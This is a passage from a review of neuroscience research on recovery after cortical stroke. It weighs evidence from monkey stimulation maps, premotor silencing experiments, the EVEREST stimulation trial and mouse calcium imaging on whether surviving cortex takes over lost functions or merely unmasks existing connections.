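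This is decisive evidence, at least for small infarcts, against the claim that a monkey must gain hand territory to regain its dexterity. The delayed-training experiment is stronger evidence than the one with untrained monkeys, because its animals had practised too and still recovered without regaining the territory. But neither experiment rules out that the map change speeds recovery or makes it more complete.

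The early-trained monkeys recovered in three to four weeks and the untrained ones in about two months. Preserved hand territory could explain the difference, but so could daily practice, because the trained monkeys were practising the same task used to measure recovery. Practice may have improved their scores through other mechanisms, such as better aim or more persistence.

It is also doubtful whether the groups differed in final ability. Nudo, Plautz and Frost concede that nobody had been able to show that the monkeys' motor abilities depended on their experience after the infarct. They suggest this could be because the groups were small and monkeys vary a lot, because counting finger flexions may miss subtle differences, or because the infarcts were so small that every animal may have compensated quickly.

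Those weaknesses also affect Makin and Krakauer's objection, which depends on the groups having recovered equally well. A count that did not register the changed movements of three monkeys out of five is poor evidence of equal recovery. The untrained monkeys might have reached their old scores by using the arm more and the fingers less, which would fit the spread of elbow and shoulder territory. If so, the groups had different maps because they recovered in different ways. This is probably the best reply to the objection, but Friel and Nudo's result weakens it, because most of their trained monkeys also changed their movements. Testing it would require filming trained and untrained monkeys with matching infarcts.

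Another reply to Makin and Krakauer is that the map may have been regrowing as the hand recovered. They compare the map before the infarct with the map after recovery, so the untrained monkeys' hand areas seem to have shrunk while their hands improved. But those areas were smaller at one month than at four, and the monkeys regained their dexterity somewhere in between. The monkeys with delayed training count against this explanation, because their hand areas were still much reduced at two months. Nishibe, Urban and colleagues, in *Rehabilitative Training Promotes Rapid Motor Recovery but Delayed Motor Map Reorganization*, similarly report that rats that began training eight days after an infarct improved quickly, while their maps reorganised later. The later reorganisation can't have caused the earlier improvement, though it might help to make it last.

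A second-lesion test would be more informative than comparing maps. Nudo, Plautz and Frost describe one in rats that had lost the forelimb area of motor cortex on both sides. The rats recovered when experimenters paired use of the forelimb with electrical stimulation deep in the brain, which probably motivated them. A new forelimb area then appeared behind and to the side of the old one, and it was larger in rats that performed better. When the experimenters removed the new area, the deficit returned. This is stronger evidence of a causal role than any of the monkey maps provide, although it would need a comparison with rats that had lost only that patch of cortex. In macaques with much larger lesions, silencing what remained of M1 did no harm, and recovery depended on premotor cortex. That result doesn't settle what happens after a small infarct, which leaves most of the hand area in place.

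Even if the spared hand area turned out to be indispensable, this would not be vicarious takeover, because most of its points already moved the hand before the infarct. Only the former elbow and shoulder points that came to move the fingers in some of the trained monkeys could have gained a new function. Makin and Krakauer suggest that weak connections from such points to the hand existed all along and that training strengthened them, which would be unmasking. The maps cannot rule this out because of how experimenters make them.

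### What a stimulation map leaves out

A motor map generally labels each point with the movement that appears at the lowest current. Suppose a point moves the elbow at 12 microamperes and would move a finger at 15. The experimenter records it as an elbow point. If training lowers the finger's threshold to 11, the same point becomes a finger point, and the finger area appears to have expanded into the elbow area, although the connection to the finger was there from the start.

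Such hidden outputs are probably common. In their review, Nudo, Plautz and Frost explain that single neurons in M1 connect to the motoneurons of several muscles and that the territories of different muscles overlap extensively. Experimenters mark points where two joints move together, but the map does not show a second movement that needs slightly more current.

The experimenters also stop at 30 microamperes, so a point that needs 35 counts as unresponsive. This matters after an infarct because surviving cortex can become harder to excite. Magnetic stimulation shows reduced excitability in patients soon after a stroke. A finger point could disappear from the map, or become an elbow point, while its fibres to the spinal cord stayed in place. This may explain some of the territory that untrained monkeys "lost" in the first month.

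Area may not be the most important feature of a map. After healthy monkeys practised on the small wells, experimenters found more points where stimulation moved the fingers together with the wrist or upper arm. These combined movements needed less current than single ones. Barbay and colleagues also found more combined movements after delayed training, so late practice changed the map even though it did not restore the hand area. It is unclear whether this change helped the monkeys. The combined movements might reflect a relearned grasp, or they might mean that the monkeys had lost some ability to move the joints separately.

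The stimulation, thirteen pulses at 350 per second, lasts about a thirtieth of a second, far less time than a monkey needs to pick up a pellet, and it usually evokes a twitch. When researchers stimulated the motor cortex of rats for half a second at a time, they evoked complex movements of several joints. After an injury and rehabilitation, the rats that recovered best tended to be those in which stimulation could again evoke the movements the injury had disrupted. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that maps of twitches may miss a kind of reorganisation more closely related to recovery.

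Finally, researchers map the cortex while the animal is under ketamine, when it isn't trying to do anything and no pellet touches its fingers. Makin and Krakauer grant that a stimulation map is closer to function than a map of sensory responses, since it shows that a patch of cortex can drive the muscles. But many of the points where stimulation moves the fingers might contribute little to the grasp, and a few surviving points might be enough for it.

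### From monkeys to the EVEREST trial

If practice could reshape the cortex beside an infarct, adding electrical stimulation during practice might reshape it more. Plautz tested this in squirrel monkeys in a study published in 2003. The infarct was larger than in the earlier experiments and destroyed the hand representation. Several weeks later, the experimenters mapped the cortex again to decide where on its surface, beside the dead tissue, to place an electrode. After several months of spontaneous recovery, the monkeys had several weeks of training combined with stimulation too weak to cause movement.

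The monkeys became more successful, faster and more efficient at the task, and they kept the gains for several months. Large areas of new hand territory appeared, mostly under the electrode. Since the monkeys received stimulation and training together, it's unclear from their improvement how much the stimulation added. The new territory is also ambiguous, like the earlier maps, because stimulation could have lowered the threshold of existing connections.

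Small clinical studies gave encouraging results. One of them, *Motor Cortex Stimulation for the Enhancement of Recovery from Stroke*, cited the work in rats and monkeys as part of its rationale, but it was unblinded and mainly tested safety. The large test was the EVEREST trial, which Levy, Harvey and colleagues (2016) reported in *Epidural Electrical Stimulation for Stroke Rehabilitation*. They randomised 164 patients who were at least four months past a stroke and had Fugl-Meyer scores between 28 and 50. They assigned 104 to have an electrode implanted and 60 to have rehabilitation alone.

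Surgeons opened the skull above the motor cortex of the damaged hemisphere and fixed the electrode to the membrane covering the brain. They chose the spot by scanning the patient's brain during wrist movements. Both groups then had about 65 hours of therapy over six weeks, and the implanted patients received stimulation during each session. A patient counted as a success if, four weeks after therapy ended, they had gained at least 4.5 points on the Fugl-Meyer scale and at least 0.21 points on a five-point test of everyday arm use.

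In the stimulation group, 32% of patients succeeded, compared with 29% of controls (P = 0.36), so the trial failed on its primary outcome. Average scores on the two scales did not differ significantly between the groups either. The implanted patients had had more severe strokes, and longer ago, which may have put them at a slight disadvantage. Nine of them had serious adverse events, mostly from the operation.

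In a later analysis, Levy and colleagues found that 39% of the stimulation group but only 15% of the controls met the success criterion at 24 weeks (P = 0.003), largely because the controls had declined. The controls had not undergone a sham operation, and all the patients knew which treatment they had received, so those with an implant may have been more hopeful and kept practising at home. The examiners did not know who had an implant, because every patient wore a cloth hood during testing.

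In 13 of the implanted patients, the electrode could make the arm or hand move. Levy and colleagues set the therapy current for these patients at half the level needed to produce a movement, a dose taken from experiments on rats. Nine of the 13 succeeded at four weeks, compared with about a quarter of the rest of the stimulation group. In patients who did not move even at the strongest current, the device ran at half its maximum output, which may have been far from the right dose.

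Perhaps stimulation works when it reaches cortex that can still drive the arm. But those 13 patients probably also had better-preserved corticospinal tracts, like the patients in earlier studies whose muscles responded to a magnetic pulse and who recovered well without an implant. The controls had no electrodes, so Levy and colleagues could not use the same test to identify similar patients among them and see how well they had done with therapy alone.

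## Macaques: premotor cortex after loss of the M1 hand area

The squirrel monkey maps could not show which cortex a recovered hand depends on. Eric Rouiller's laboratory in Fribourg tested this in macaques by silencing candidate areas after the hand had recovered. The hand depended on premotor cortex in the damaged hemisphere, and usually also on what was left of M1. It is harder to decide whether premotor cortex had gained a function, because it already had a hand area and its own fibres to the spinal cord.

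### The 1999 experiment

Liu and Rouiller (1999, *Mechanisms of recovery of dexterity following unilateral lesion of the sensorimotor cortex*) trained two macaques to pick up food with a precision grip and mapped the hand area of M1 in both hemispheres. They then injected ibotenic acid, which kills nerve cells, into the area for the preferred hand. The acid spread and destroyed a good part of the hand area in the primary somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the skin and joints.

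Within minutes the monkeys lost all dexterity in that hand, and none returned for one to two months. The hand then improved over three to four months and levelled off at 30% of its score before the lesion. Nine months after the lesion, Liu and Rouiller mapped M1 again and found no point in either hemisphere that moved the recovered hand.

They then silenced M1 and premotor cortex on each side with muscimol. Silencing M1 had no effect in either hemisphere, but silencing premotor cortex in the damaged hemisphere abolished the recovered dexterity.

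Hoogewoud and colleagues later reanalysed the data from both monkeys and found that M1 had made some difference after all. The original score was the total number of pellets a monkey took in 60 seconds from a board with 25 vertical and 25 horizontal slots. The horizontal slots are harder because the monkey also has to turn its wrist. They separated the two kinds of slot and timed each grip from the finger's first touch to the pellet's removal. When M1 was silent, both monkeys took longer to grip pellets in the horizontal slots, but not in the vertical ones.

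The reanalysis also shows a weakness in the premotor result. In one of the two monkeys, the experimenters silenced dorsal (upper) and ventral (lower) premotor cortex together. Silencing part of ventral premotor cortex also disrupts grip in uninjured monkeys, so the result from that one monkey doesn't show that the lesion changed anything.

### Five more monkeys

Hoogewoud and colleagues ran the same test on five more macaques, most with smaller lesions. Three had received an antibody against Nogo-A, a protein that inhibits the growth of nerve fibres, but silencing had similar effects in treated and untreated animals. The table shows which slots became harder when each area of the damaged hemisphere was silenced. The monkeys with lesions of 63 and 113 mm³ are from the 1999 study.

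| M1 lesion (mm³) | Remaining M1 | Dorsal premotor | Ventral premotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Both | Horizontal | Neither |
| 20 | Both | Both | Both |
| 20 | Both | Both | Both, but only at one time point |
| 42 | Both | Both | Neither |
| 63 | Horizontal | Horizontal (silenced with ventral) | Horizontal (silenced with dorsal) |
| 78 | Vertical | Vertical | Not tested |
| 113 | Horizontal | Horizontal | Horizontal |

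Silencing the rest of M1 impaired both kinds of grip in the four monkeys with the smallest lesions, but only one kind in the other three. Hoogewoud and colleagues propose that a small lesion leaves more M1 to support recovery, while a large one makes the hand more dependent on other motor areas. The table fits the proposed role of M1 after small lesions well. There is less evidence for greater dependence on other areas after large lesions, because silencing dorsal premotor cortex did not affect more kinds of grip in those monkeys. However, the table shows only whether a grip was impaired, not how severely, and the monkeys with the largest lesions had little dexterity left to lose.

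Ventral premotor cortex seemed less important than dorsal, but this may be partly an artefact. The chamber over the brain gave poorer access to the ventral area, so that area usually received less muscimol. The experimenters also silenced each area only once per monkey, to avoid damaging the cortex with repeated injections.

Hoogewoud and colleagues conclude that the lesion made dorsal premotor cortex important, because in their laboratory's earlier work uninjured monkeys had stayed dexterous when it was silenced. That earlier result came from different animals and, as already noted, is not quite settled.

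### Old grips and new ones

Hoogewoud and colleagues filmed the monkeys before the lesion and after recovery and compared their grips. Most animals took pellets from horizontal slots with the tips of the thumb and index finger while bending the wrist towards the little finger. They could also trap the pellet against the middle of the index finger, which needs less wrist bending, or rotate the arm and approach from behind.

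Keeping old movements was linked to better recovery on the horizontal slots, where monkeys that kept their mix of grips from before the injury regained 77 to 91% of their score and the others regained 11 to 60%. The monkey that regained 77% still used its usual grip, but with significantly less bend in the wrist than before the injury. The link did not hold for the vertical slots, where five of the six monkeys changed their mix of grips and four of those five still regained at least 77%.

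Five of the filmed monkeys also took part in the silencing tests. Silencing dorsal premotor cortex impaired the horizontal grip in both monkeys that had changed their movements and in two of the three that had not. Dorsal premotor cortex therefore seems to support old movements as well as new ones, although five animals is a small sample.

### Ventral premotor cortex first, M1 later

Murata, Higo and colleagues (2015), in *Temporal Plasticity Involved in Recovery from Manual Dexterity Deficit after Motor Cortex*, tracked brain activity during recovery and also silenced brain areas. They made small lesions in the M1 hand area of macaques that had learned to take food through an aperture. RIKEN, one of the institutes involved, reports in *Watching rehabilitation rewire the damaged brain* (2015) that the monkeys succeeded 80% of the time after a month of daily training, and that after two months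 they were almost as dexterous as before the lesion.

The researchers used positron emission tomography to scan two monkeys as the animals did the task. Ventral premotor cortex was very active, particularly one to two months after the lesion. When they silenced this area in two other recovering monkeys, the animals could no longer grasp the food. The M1 tissue bordering the lesion became more strongly connected later. AIST (2015) reports that this tissue was active several months after the hand had recovered.

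In this experiment, silencing perilesional M1 at the later stage impaired the precision grip. Murata and colleagues concluded that ventral premotor cortex is important early in recovery and that perilesional M1 is important especially later.

They also silenced these regions before the lesion, so they had a better baseline for ventral premotor cortex than the Fribourg experiments did. Imaging Technology News (2015) reports that silencing ventral premotor cortex early in recovery impaired the precision grip, even when the experimenters confined the drug to parts that had not been essential to hand movements before the lesion.

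Silencing the perilesional tissue, by contrast, impaired other kinds of grip before the lesion but only the precision grip late in recovery. RIKEN (2015) describes the area as having become devoted to movements related to precision grip, but other areas may instead have become able to manage the simpler grips without it. Either way, this part of M1 was already involved in gripping, so its role changed at most in emphasis.

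Lesion size probably explains much of the difference from the 1999 experiment. Liu and Rouiller's lesions left no M1 point that still moved the hand, so perilesional M1 could contribute little at any stage. The Fribourg monkeys with smaller lesions fit Murata's sequence better. In tests after their recovery had levelled off, the remaining M1 mattered in every animal, but ventral premotor cortex mattered in only some.

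Training may also affect recovery. Hoogewoud and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Murata's group in which intensively trained monkeys tended to regain the original precision grip, while untrained ones mostly found other ways to take the food. They describe their own monkeys' training as intermediate. But the monkeys in both laboratories practised, so the silencing results can't show whether practice changes which area the hand depends on.

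### When the infarct is in the internal capsule

An infarct in the internal capsule can cut M1's fibres while leaving M1 intact. Kato, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *Functional near-infrared-spectroscopy-based measurement of changes in cortical activity in macaques*, produced such infarcts in two macaques by injecting a substance that constricts blood vessels. They measured changes in blood oxygen by shining near-infrared light through the skull while the monkeys picked up food. After recovery, both animals showed a stronger response in ventral premotor cortex, but in opposite hemispheres.

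| | Monkey 1 | Monkey 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Infarct within the internal capsule | 38 mm³ | 118 mm³ |
| Time until success levelled off | 60 days | 100 days |
| Precision grip, compared with before | 91% | 64% |
| Hemisphere with the clearest premotor increase | Damaged | Undamaged |
| Effect of silencing that premotor area | Affected hand worse with small food wells, not with the largest | Affected hand worse at taking food from a slit |

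In Monkey 2, silencing ventral premotor cortex in the damaged hemisphere had a slight effect that was not statistically significant. This monkey's larger infarct may have cut fibres from that area as well as from M1, making the undamaged hemisphere the more likely source of recovery. This is a guess, because there was only one animal with each size of infarct.

The silencing took place 152 to 203 days after the infarcts, well after the period when Murata and colleagues found ventral premotor cortex most active. The sequence they observed is therefore not fixed, and may depend on whether M1 still has fibres through which it can resume control.

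In Monkey 2, silencing the right premotor area impaired the right hand, on the same side of the body, but had no effect on the healthy left hand, which the right hemisphere mainly controls. The M1 controlling the left hand was presumably intact, which could have hidden any contribution from the premotor area. Kato and colleagues silenced these areas only after the infarcts, so there is no pre-infarct result for comparison.

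### New fibres from an old hand area

In 2003 Frost and colleagues reported that the hand map in ventral premotor cortex grew after M1 infarcts in squirrel monkeys, and that it grew more after larger infarcts. This could be because premotor cortex was replacing M1, or because losing M1 made premotor cortex easier to excite. As with the M1 maps, a lower threshold can make the map look larger even if the area has not taken on a new function.

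In *Extensive Cortical Rewiring after Brain Injury*, Dancause, Barbay and colleagues (2005) looked for changes in the fibres themselves by injecting a tracer into the hand area of ventral premotor cortex at least five months after an infarct in the M1 hand area. Nudo, who worked on the study, writes that most of the premotor area's connections within the cortex were unchanged. But compared with uninjured monkeys, the injured ones had many new premotor fibre endings in the hand areas of the somatosensory cortex. More somatosensory cells also sent fibres to the premotor area. Near the infarct, premotor fibres took a markedly different course.

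M1 normally has direct connections with the somatosensory cortex, and the infarct destroys many of them. Nudo suggests that the new fibres may restore motor areas' access to signals from the hand. This is plausible, since a monkey needs to feel whether it is holding a pellet, but a tracer shows only where fibres go, not whether the animal uses them. The experiment also didn't test whether removing the new connections made the grip worse.

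The new fibres came from an area that already contained a hand representation. Dancause, Barbay and colleagues (2006) mapped the connections of the same hand representation in uninjured squirrel monkeys in *Ipsilateral connections of the ventral premotor cortex in a New World primate*.

It remains unclear how premotor commands reach the fingers after an M1 lesion. Hoogewoud and colleagues list several possible routes. Premotor cortex might work through surviving parts of M1, much as it does in a healthy monkey. Its own corticospinal fibres might grow down to the hand's motoneurons, or it might act through the somatosensory cortex or the brainstem. If premotor cortex works through surviving M1, it has hardly taken over, because the old route is still in use.

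### Premotor neurons after the loss of M1

Some changes in premotor cortex appear far too soon for new fibres to explain them. Moreau-Debord, Serrano and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex after Brain Injury*, recorded from individual neurons in the ventral premotor cortex of both hemispheres in two macaques, before and after injecting muscimol into the M1 hand area on one side. Half an hour after the injection, many neurons had changed how they fired during grasping, some firing more and others less. These changes occurred in both hemispheres and during movements of either arm.

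At that point the monkeys were clumsy but could still complete some trials. Three hours after the injection they could not do the task at all. The early changes did not preserve their grip, and Moreau-Debord and colleagues doubt that such changes play an active part in movement at this stage. A scan that shows altered premotor activity soon after a stroke is therefore poor evidence that premotor cortex has taken over.

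In a 2025 preprint, *Separable global and local beta burst dynamics in motor cortex of primates*, Khanna, Farrokhi and colleagues followed the process over a longer period. They destroyed the arm and hand area of M1 in two macaques and recorded from ventral premotor cortex as the animals recovered. As grasping improved, premotor neurons fired more during the grasp. Firing during the reach did not change, and reaching had been less impaired initially.

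Beta bursts, which are brief spells of rhythmic activity at roughly 10 to 35 cycles per second, also changed as the monkeys recovered. Early on, many bursts occurred across the cortex and deeper structures at the same time, and the monkeys moved more slowly during them. Later, these widespread bursts became less common around the start of the grasp, while bursts confined to small patches of cortex became more common. Khanna and colleagues found both kinds in healthy monkeys too, so the change may be a return towards normal.

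The same caution applies to the rise in firing. The surgeons implanted the premotor electrodes during the operation that destroyed M1, so there are no recordings from before the injury. The premotor neurons may have been firing more than before the injury, or they may have been recovering from a temporary loss of activity. The experiment also did not test whether the monkeys needed these neurons.

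### Do fast learners recover faster?

If premotor cortex has to learn to do what M1 did, monkeys that learned the pellet task quickly might also recover quickly. Rouiller (2026), in *Is there a correlation between functional recovery of manual dexterity after motor cortex lesion*, tested this in 13 macaques that his laboratory had followed from their first attempts at the task. For each animal, he calculated a learning slope (pellets gained divided by days to the plateau) and a corresponding slope for recovery after an M1 lesion.

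Instead, monkeys with steeper learning slopes tended to have shallower recovery slopes (p < 0.05). The pattern also appeared in the further improvement of six monkeys treated to promote recovery. Rouiller suggests that learning and recovery may rely on different mechanisms.

Lesion size could explain part of this, because the two monkeys with the steepest learning slopes also had the two largest lesions, of 69 and 113 mm³. The rank correlation between the two slopes is about −0.55 across all 13 monkeys in Rouiller's table, but only about −0.27 without those two.

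The slopes also measure different things. Before any practice, the monkeys took between 9 and 33.5 pellets in 30 seconds, so the learning slope describes how they improved a grip that already worked. One monkey had a slope of almost zero because it was good at the task from the start. After the lesion, every monkey began from nothing, and 10 of the 13 levelled off below their beginner scores before treatment. They were regaining the ability to grip at all rather than relearning the finer points of the task.

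For the same reason, the figures don't establish savings. Eleven monkeys had a steeper slope in recovery than in learning, but this may be because the first few pellets are easier to gain than the last few.

### Takeover or greater reliance

The silencing experiments show that a recovered hand can depend on premotor cortex in a way that a healthy hand does not. The evidence is strongest for dorsal premotor cortex and for the ventral premotor sites that Murata and colleagues found inessential before the lesion. It is less clear that either area acquired a new function, because an intact M1 may mask what premotor cortex contributes in a healthy monkey.

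Even if premotor cortex had been contributing all along, it could not immediately replace M1. In Liu and Rouiller's monkeys, the hand lost its dexterity within minutes of the lesion, although the lesion spared premotor cortex, and the hand took months to recover. Either diaschisis temporarily disabled premotor cortex, or its influence on the hand had to grow. The slow recovery and the new fibres in squirrel monkeys make growth plausible, but neither rules out diaschisis.

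On balance, the evidence favours increased reliance on an existing premotor hand area over vicarious takeover in the strict sense. The area had a hand map and spinal connections before the lesion, and the dexterity it supported afterwards was usually incomplete. After small lesions, the remaining M1 also contributed. Murata's ventral sites are the best candidates for a real takeover, because they became essential only after the lesion.

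One could test those sites by weakening M1 slightly in an uninjured monkey, as Moreau-Debord and colleagues did in the first half hour of their experiment, and then silencing the same premotor site. If the weakened grip then failed, the site probably contributed to grip before any lesion. If the grip was no worse than with M1 weakened alone, the case for a new function would be considerably stronger.

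## Mice: whether surviving neurons take on the work of the dead ones

Silencing premotor cortex in macaques showed that a recovered hand can depend on that area more than a healthy hand does, but it did not show whether the area had gained a function. This is hard to determine partly because any area contains a mixture of neurons. Suppose 14% of the neurons in a patch of cortex respond to a particular whisker, and a stroke destroys that whisker's main area. If the 14% then respond more strongly, a map may show the whisker's territory moving into the patch, although no neuron has changed what it responds to. If individual neurons had taken over, some that did not respond to the whisker before the injury would respond to it afterwards. To find them, experimenters have to record from single neurons in the same animal before and after the injury.

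Calcium imaging makes this possible. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires, so experimenters label neurons with a substance that glows more brightly as calcium rises. They replace a piece of the skull with glass and scan the cortex with a two-photon microscope, which can distinguish single cells a tenth or two of a millimetre below the surface. Then they stimulate a limb or a whisker and see which cells light up. Early experiments used an injected dye that lasted one session. Newer ones use mice whose neurons make a fluorescent protein, so experimenters can image the same patch of cortex for months. The glow in a cell body mostly reflects firing, so the method misses inputs too weak to make the neuron fire.

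### Neurons that respond to several limbs

The best-known evidence for retuning comes from Winship and Murphy (2008), in *In Vivo Calcium Imaging Reveals Functional Rewiring of Single Somatosensory Neurons*. They injected mice with a light-sensitive dye and shone a green laser on the forelimb area of the somatosensory cortex. This clotted the blood there and left an infarct up to about a millimetre wide. Two weeks, one month or two months later, they vibrated each of the four limbs in turn and recorded from neurons near the infarct.

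In uninjured mice, the hindlimb area lies beside the forelimb area, with a sharp border between them. About 27% of neurons in the hindlimb area responded to the hindlimb on the opposite side of the body, and only about 1% to the opposite forelimb. Two weeks after the stroke, these neurons were still normally selective in three of four mice. At one month, they were less selective in all six mice studied.

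| Neurons in the hindlimb area that responded to | Uninjured mice | One month after the stroke |
|---|---|---|
| One limb | 28.2% | 45.2% |
| Two limbs | 1.3% | 14.8% |
| Three or four limbs | 0.1% | 5.2% |

By two months, selectivity remained abnormal in only three of six mice. A new forelimb region had also appeared behind the old one, in cortex that hardly responded to the forelimb in uninjured animals. *In Vivo Voltage-Sensitive Dye Imaging in Adult Mice Reveals That Somatosensory Maps* (Brown, Aminoltejari and colleagues, 2009) similarly reported that maps lost to a stroke reappeared over weeks, both beside the infarct and farther away, and that their responses lasted longer than normal.

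Winship and Murphy could image each mouse's neurons only once, because the mouse did not survive the session, so they compared injured mice with uninjured ones. The differences are probably too large to be chance variation between animals, but no one saw an individual neuron change.

The pattern of the new responses is a bigger problem for takeover. Neurons in the hindlimb area also became much more likely to respond to the two limbs on the same side of the body as the stroke. The main cortical areas for those limbs are in the other, intact hemisphere, so there was no lost function to take over. A general rise in excitability would explain this better, and Winship and Murphy cite evidence that perilesional cortex is unusually excitable for weeks, peaking at about four weeks. They suggest that the neurons may always have received weak inputs from all four limbs, which were unmasked after the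 stroke when they became strong enough to make the neurons fire.

Unmasking may begin within minutes. In *Targeted mini-strokes produce changes in interhemispheric sensory signal processing*, Mohajerani, Aminoltejari and Murphy (2011) blocked one small artery over the forelimb area of mice. Both hemispheres' responses to touch changed almost at once, and they attribute the change to a loss of inhibition.

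### Destroying the cortex of one whisker

Zeiger, Marosi and colleagues (2021), in *Barrel cortex plasticity after photothrombotic stroke involves potentiating responses of pre-existing circuits*, set out to test takeover directly, with recordings from before the stroke. They used the part of the mouse somatosensory cortex that serves the whiskers. Each whisker has its own cluster of neurons there, called a barrel, and researchers name both by row and position, such as C1 or D3. This area is a promising place to look for takeover because a minority of the neurons in each barrel already respond to neighbouring whiskers, and neurons there can change which whisker they prefer. When experimenters pluck all but one of a healthy mouse's whiskers, neurons shift towards the one that remains.

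Zeiger and colleagues used the dye-and-laser method to destroy the C1 barrel and parts of the neighboring barrels. They then looked for C1 responses in the surviving cortex in three ways.

The first method was to photograph the cortex under red light, which shows where blood oxygen changes when a whisker moves. The C1 map disappeared after the stroke and had not come back a month later, while the D3 map did not change. But this method might miss a few scattered neurons, and a stroke can disturb the blood flow it depends on.

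They therefore also used calcium imaging in the spared D3 barrel. Before the stroke, 32.6% of the neurons there responded to whisker D3 and 13.9% to whisker C1. The share responding to C1 fell to under 2% by the fifth day and was still below its starting level at one month. The takeover hypothesis predicted that this share would rise above its starting level as D3 neurons took over responding to C1.

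For the third method, they used mice engineered so that neurons active during a chosen period turn permanently red. Two months after the stroke, they trimmed every whisker on both sides of the face except the C1 whisker opposite the damaged hemisphere. The next day they injected the drug that opens the labelling period and let the mice explore a dark cage full of tunnels and toys for six hours. The barrels around the infarct contained no more red neurons than the same barrels in uninjured mice.

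### Plucking the other whiskers

Perhaps neurons retune only when the animal has to use the affected part, as in rehabilitation. In a further experiment, Zeiger and colleagues plucked every whisker but C1 from one side of the snout in ten mice. They started the day after the stroke and repeated the plucking three times a week for a month. Eight other mice had strokes but kept their whiskers.

Before the stroke, 14.1% of neurons in the surrounding barrels responded to C1 in the plucked group and 17.2% in the unplucked group. Both figures dropped in the first two weeks and returned to their old level after one to two months, but neither rose above it. Across both groups, only one mouse in 18 ended with a significantly higher percentage than it started with.

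Plucking did make the neurons respond more reliably. C1-responsive neurons in the plucked group fired to 23.2% of whisker movements before the stroke and 30.8% on day 13. In the unplucked group, the percentage fell. Zeiger and colleagues conclude that forced use strengthens the circuits that already served the whisker and does not recruit new ones.

Their evidence against an increase in the number of responsive neurons is strong. Their evidence that the same neurons responded throughout is weaker, because they compared percentages between sessions. If some neurons permanently lost their C1 response and an equal number gained one, the total would still return to 14% and the comparison would miss the retuning. The return to 14% also needs an explanation. If the neighbours had been getting part of their C1 signal through the C1 barrel, that signal must later have reached them by another route,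 which had either grown or become stronger.

They also did the calcium imaging under light anaesthesia, and only in the upper layers of the cortex. The labelling experiment avoids both limitations, but it included only four mice with strokes, so it could have missed a modest increase. The experiments show what the neurons did after the stroke, but they didn't test how well the mice could feel with the C1 whisker, and they don't show which neurons a recovered ability depends on.

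It is uncertain how far the result applies outside the whisker area. Zeiger and colleagues note that the 2008 study examined a different region and used a different kind of recording. But the early fall does not seem limited to the whisker area. In *Longitudinal functional imaging of VIP interneurons reveals sup-population specific effects of stroke*, a smaller share of one class of inhibitory neurons near the infarct responded to the forelimb in the first week after a stroke. Mice given a treatment to stimulate these cells did not show the drop.

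### Recording from awake mice

Bandet and Winship (2024), in *Aberrant cortical activity, functional connectivity, and neural assembly architecture after photothrombotic stroke*, studied the forelimb area again with better tools. They held each mouse's head still while it walked in a floating cage, and imaged the same two patches of cortex before the stroke and every week for two months afterward. One patch bordered the infarct, and the other lay to the side of the hindlimb area, in a region where earlier work suggested the forelimb map would reappear.

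Maps made under anaesthesia at eight weeks showed the forelimb's territory shifting into that second region. But in the awake mice, the neurons there had not measurably changed how much they fired, how strongly they were linked with one another, or which of them fired together. Such changes occurred only in the cortex right beside the infarct and were absent just 0.75 mm away. Neurons beside the infarct fired less in the first week, and mice with less firing slipped more often with the affected limbs when crossing a narrow beam. The slips had largely stopped by the second week, although some of the groupings among neurons stayed abnormal for the full two months.

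The two kinds of recording are not directly comparable. In the awake mice, Bandet and Winship measured activity during walking and rest, not responses to a touch on the forelimb, and a neuron could change what it responds to without firing more or less overall. But they also found that at eight weeks the second region responded to the forelimb more weakly than before the stroke, even though the map now showed the forelimb there, which is a reason to distrust the map.

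This can happen because researchers draw such maps with a cutoff. In the 2008 study, for example, the forelimb map included every point that responded at least half as strongly as the strongest point. Suppose the forelimb area responds with a strength of 10 and a neighbouring region with a strength of 4. The cutoff is 5, so the neighbour is left off the map. After a stroke destroys the forelimb area, the neighbour's response falls to 3, but this is now the strongest response. The cutoff drops to 1.5, and the neighbour appears on the map as the new forelimb area. Bandet and Winship could not tell whether their map had shifted because of a cutoff effect like this or through unmasking.

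### Three criteria for reorganisation

Makin and Krakauer, whose objection to the squirrel monkey maps came up earlier, treat the whisker experiment as the model for a much wider claim. They argue that the cortex does not reorganise at all, in adults or in infants, after losing either tissue or input. By their definition, an area has reorganised only if it meets three criteria:

1. It receives an input it did not have before or, in motor cortex, produces a new output.
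2. It performs a computation that the same area does not perform in a typical animal.
3. The animal's behaviour depends on these changes.

Elsewhere in the paper they make the third criterion stricter and ask for a new pattern of connections with the rest of the brain.

Makin and Krakauer's alternative explanation is mostly the unmasking of existing connections. When experimenters cut the nerve that serves part of a monkey's palm, the cortex that had responded to the palm began to respond to the back of the hand. Most of this change was present on the same day, so the connections must already have been there. The responses became more precise over the following months, which Makin and Krakauer regard as ordinary learning.

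They think some remapping is an artefact of the analysis, not even unmasking. Researchers often label each point of the cortex with the body part that activates it most and ignore the rest. One experiment mapped the fingers in people's brains with a scan, then repeated the scan after numbing the index finger with a nerve block. On the second map, the thumb and middle finger seemed to have spread into the index finger's area. But with the index finger numb, each point could only be labelled with one of the other four fingers. When the researchers went back to the first scan, taken before the nerve block, and left out the index finger, they got a statistically identical map.

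Suppose a point responds to the index finger with a strength of 6 and to the middle finger with a strength of 4, so it is labelled an index-finger point. If input from the index finger is lost, the point is relabelled a middle-finger point, even though its response to the middle finger is still 4. Makin and Krakauer do not claim that all remapping is like this, and a nerve block is too brief to rule out slower changes. But any map that labels each point by its strongest response will show an apparent invasion when one of the inputs is lost, so the map alone is not evidence that an invasion occurred.

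Much of their case concerns cortex that has lost its input, as in amputation or blindness. The researchers asked a man who had lost his hand more than 30 years earlier to imagine moving its fingers, and found that his cortex still had an orderly map of them. This is good evidence that an area keeps its original function when it loses its input, but it is less informative about stroke, where the area itself is dead and the question is what its neighbours can do.

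### The hardest cases for their view

Two animal experiments come closer to takeover than anything in the stroke literature. In newborn ferrets, surgeons redirected fibres from the eye into the auditory part of the thalamus. The auditory cortex then developed a map of line orientation, as visual cortex normally does, and the ferrets could use this pathway to tell lights from sounds. They lost this ability when the experimenters destroyed the auditory cortex. Makin and Krakauer reply that surgeons created the new input, and that detecting a light requires only a general kind of signal processing that auditory and visual cortex share.

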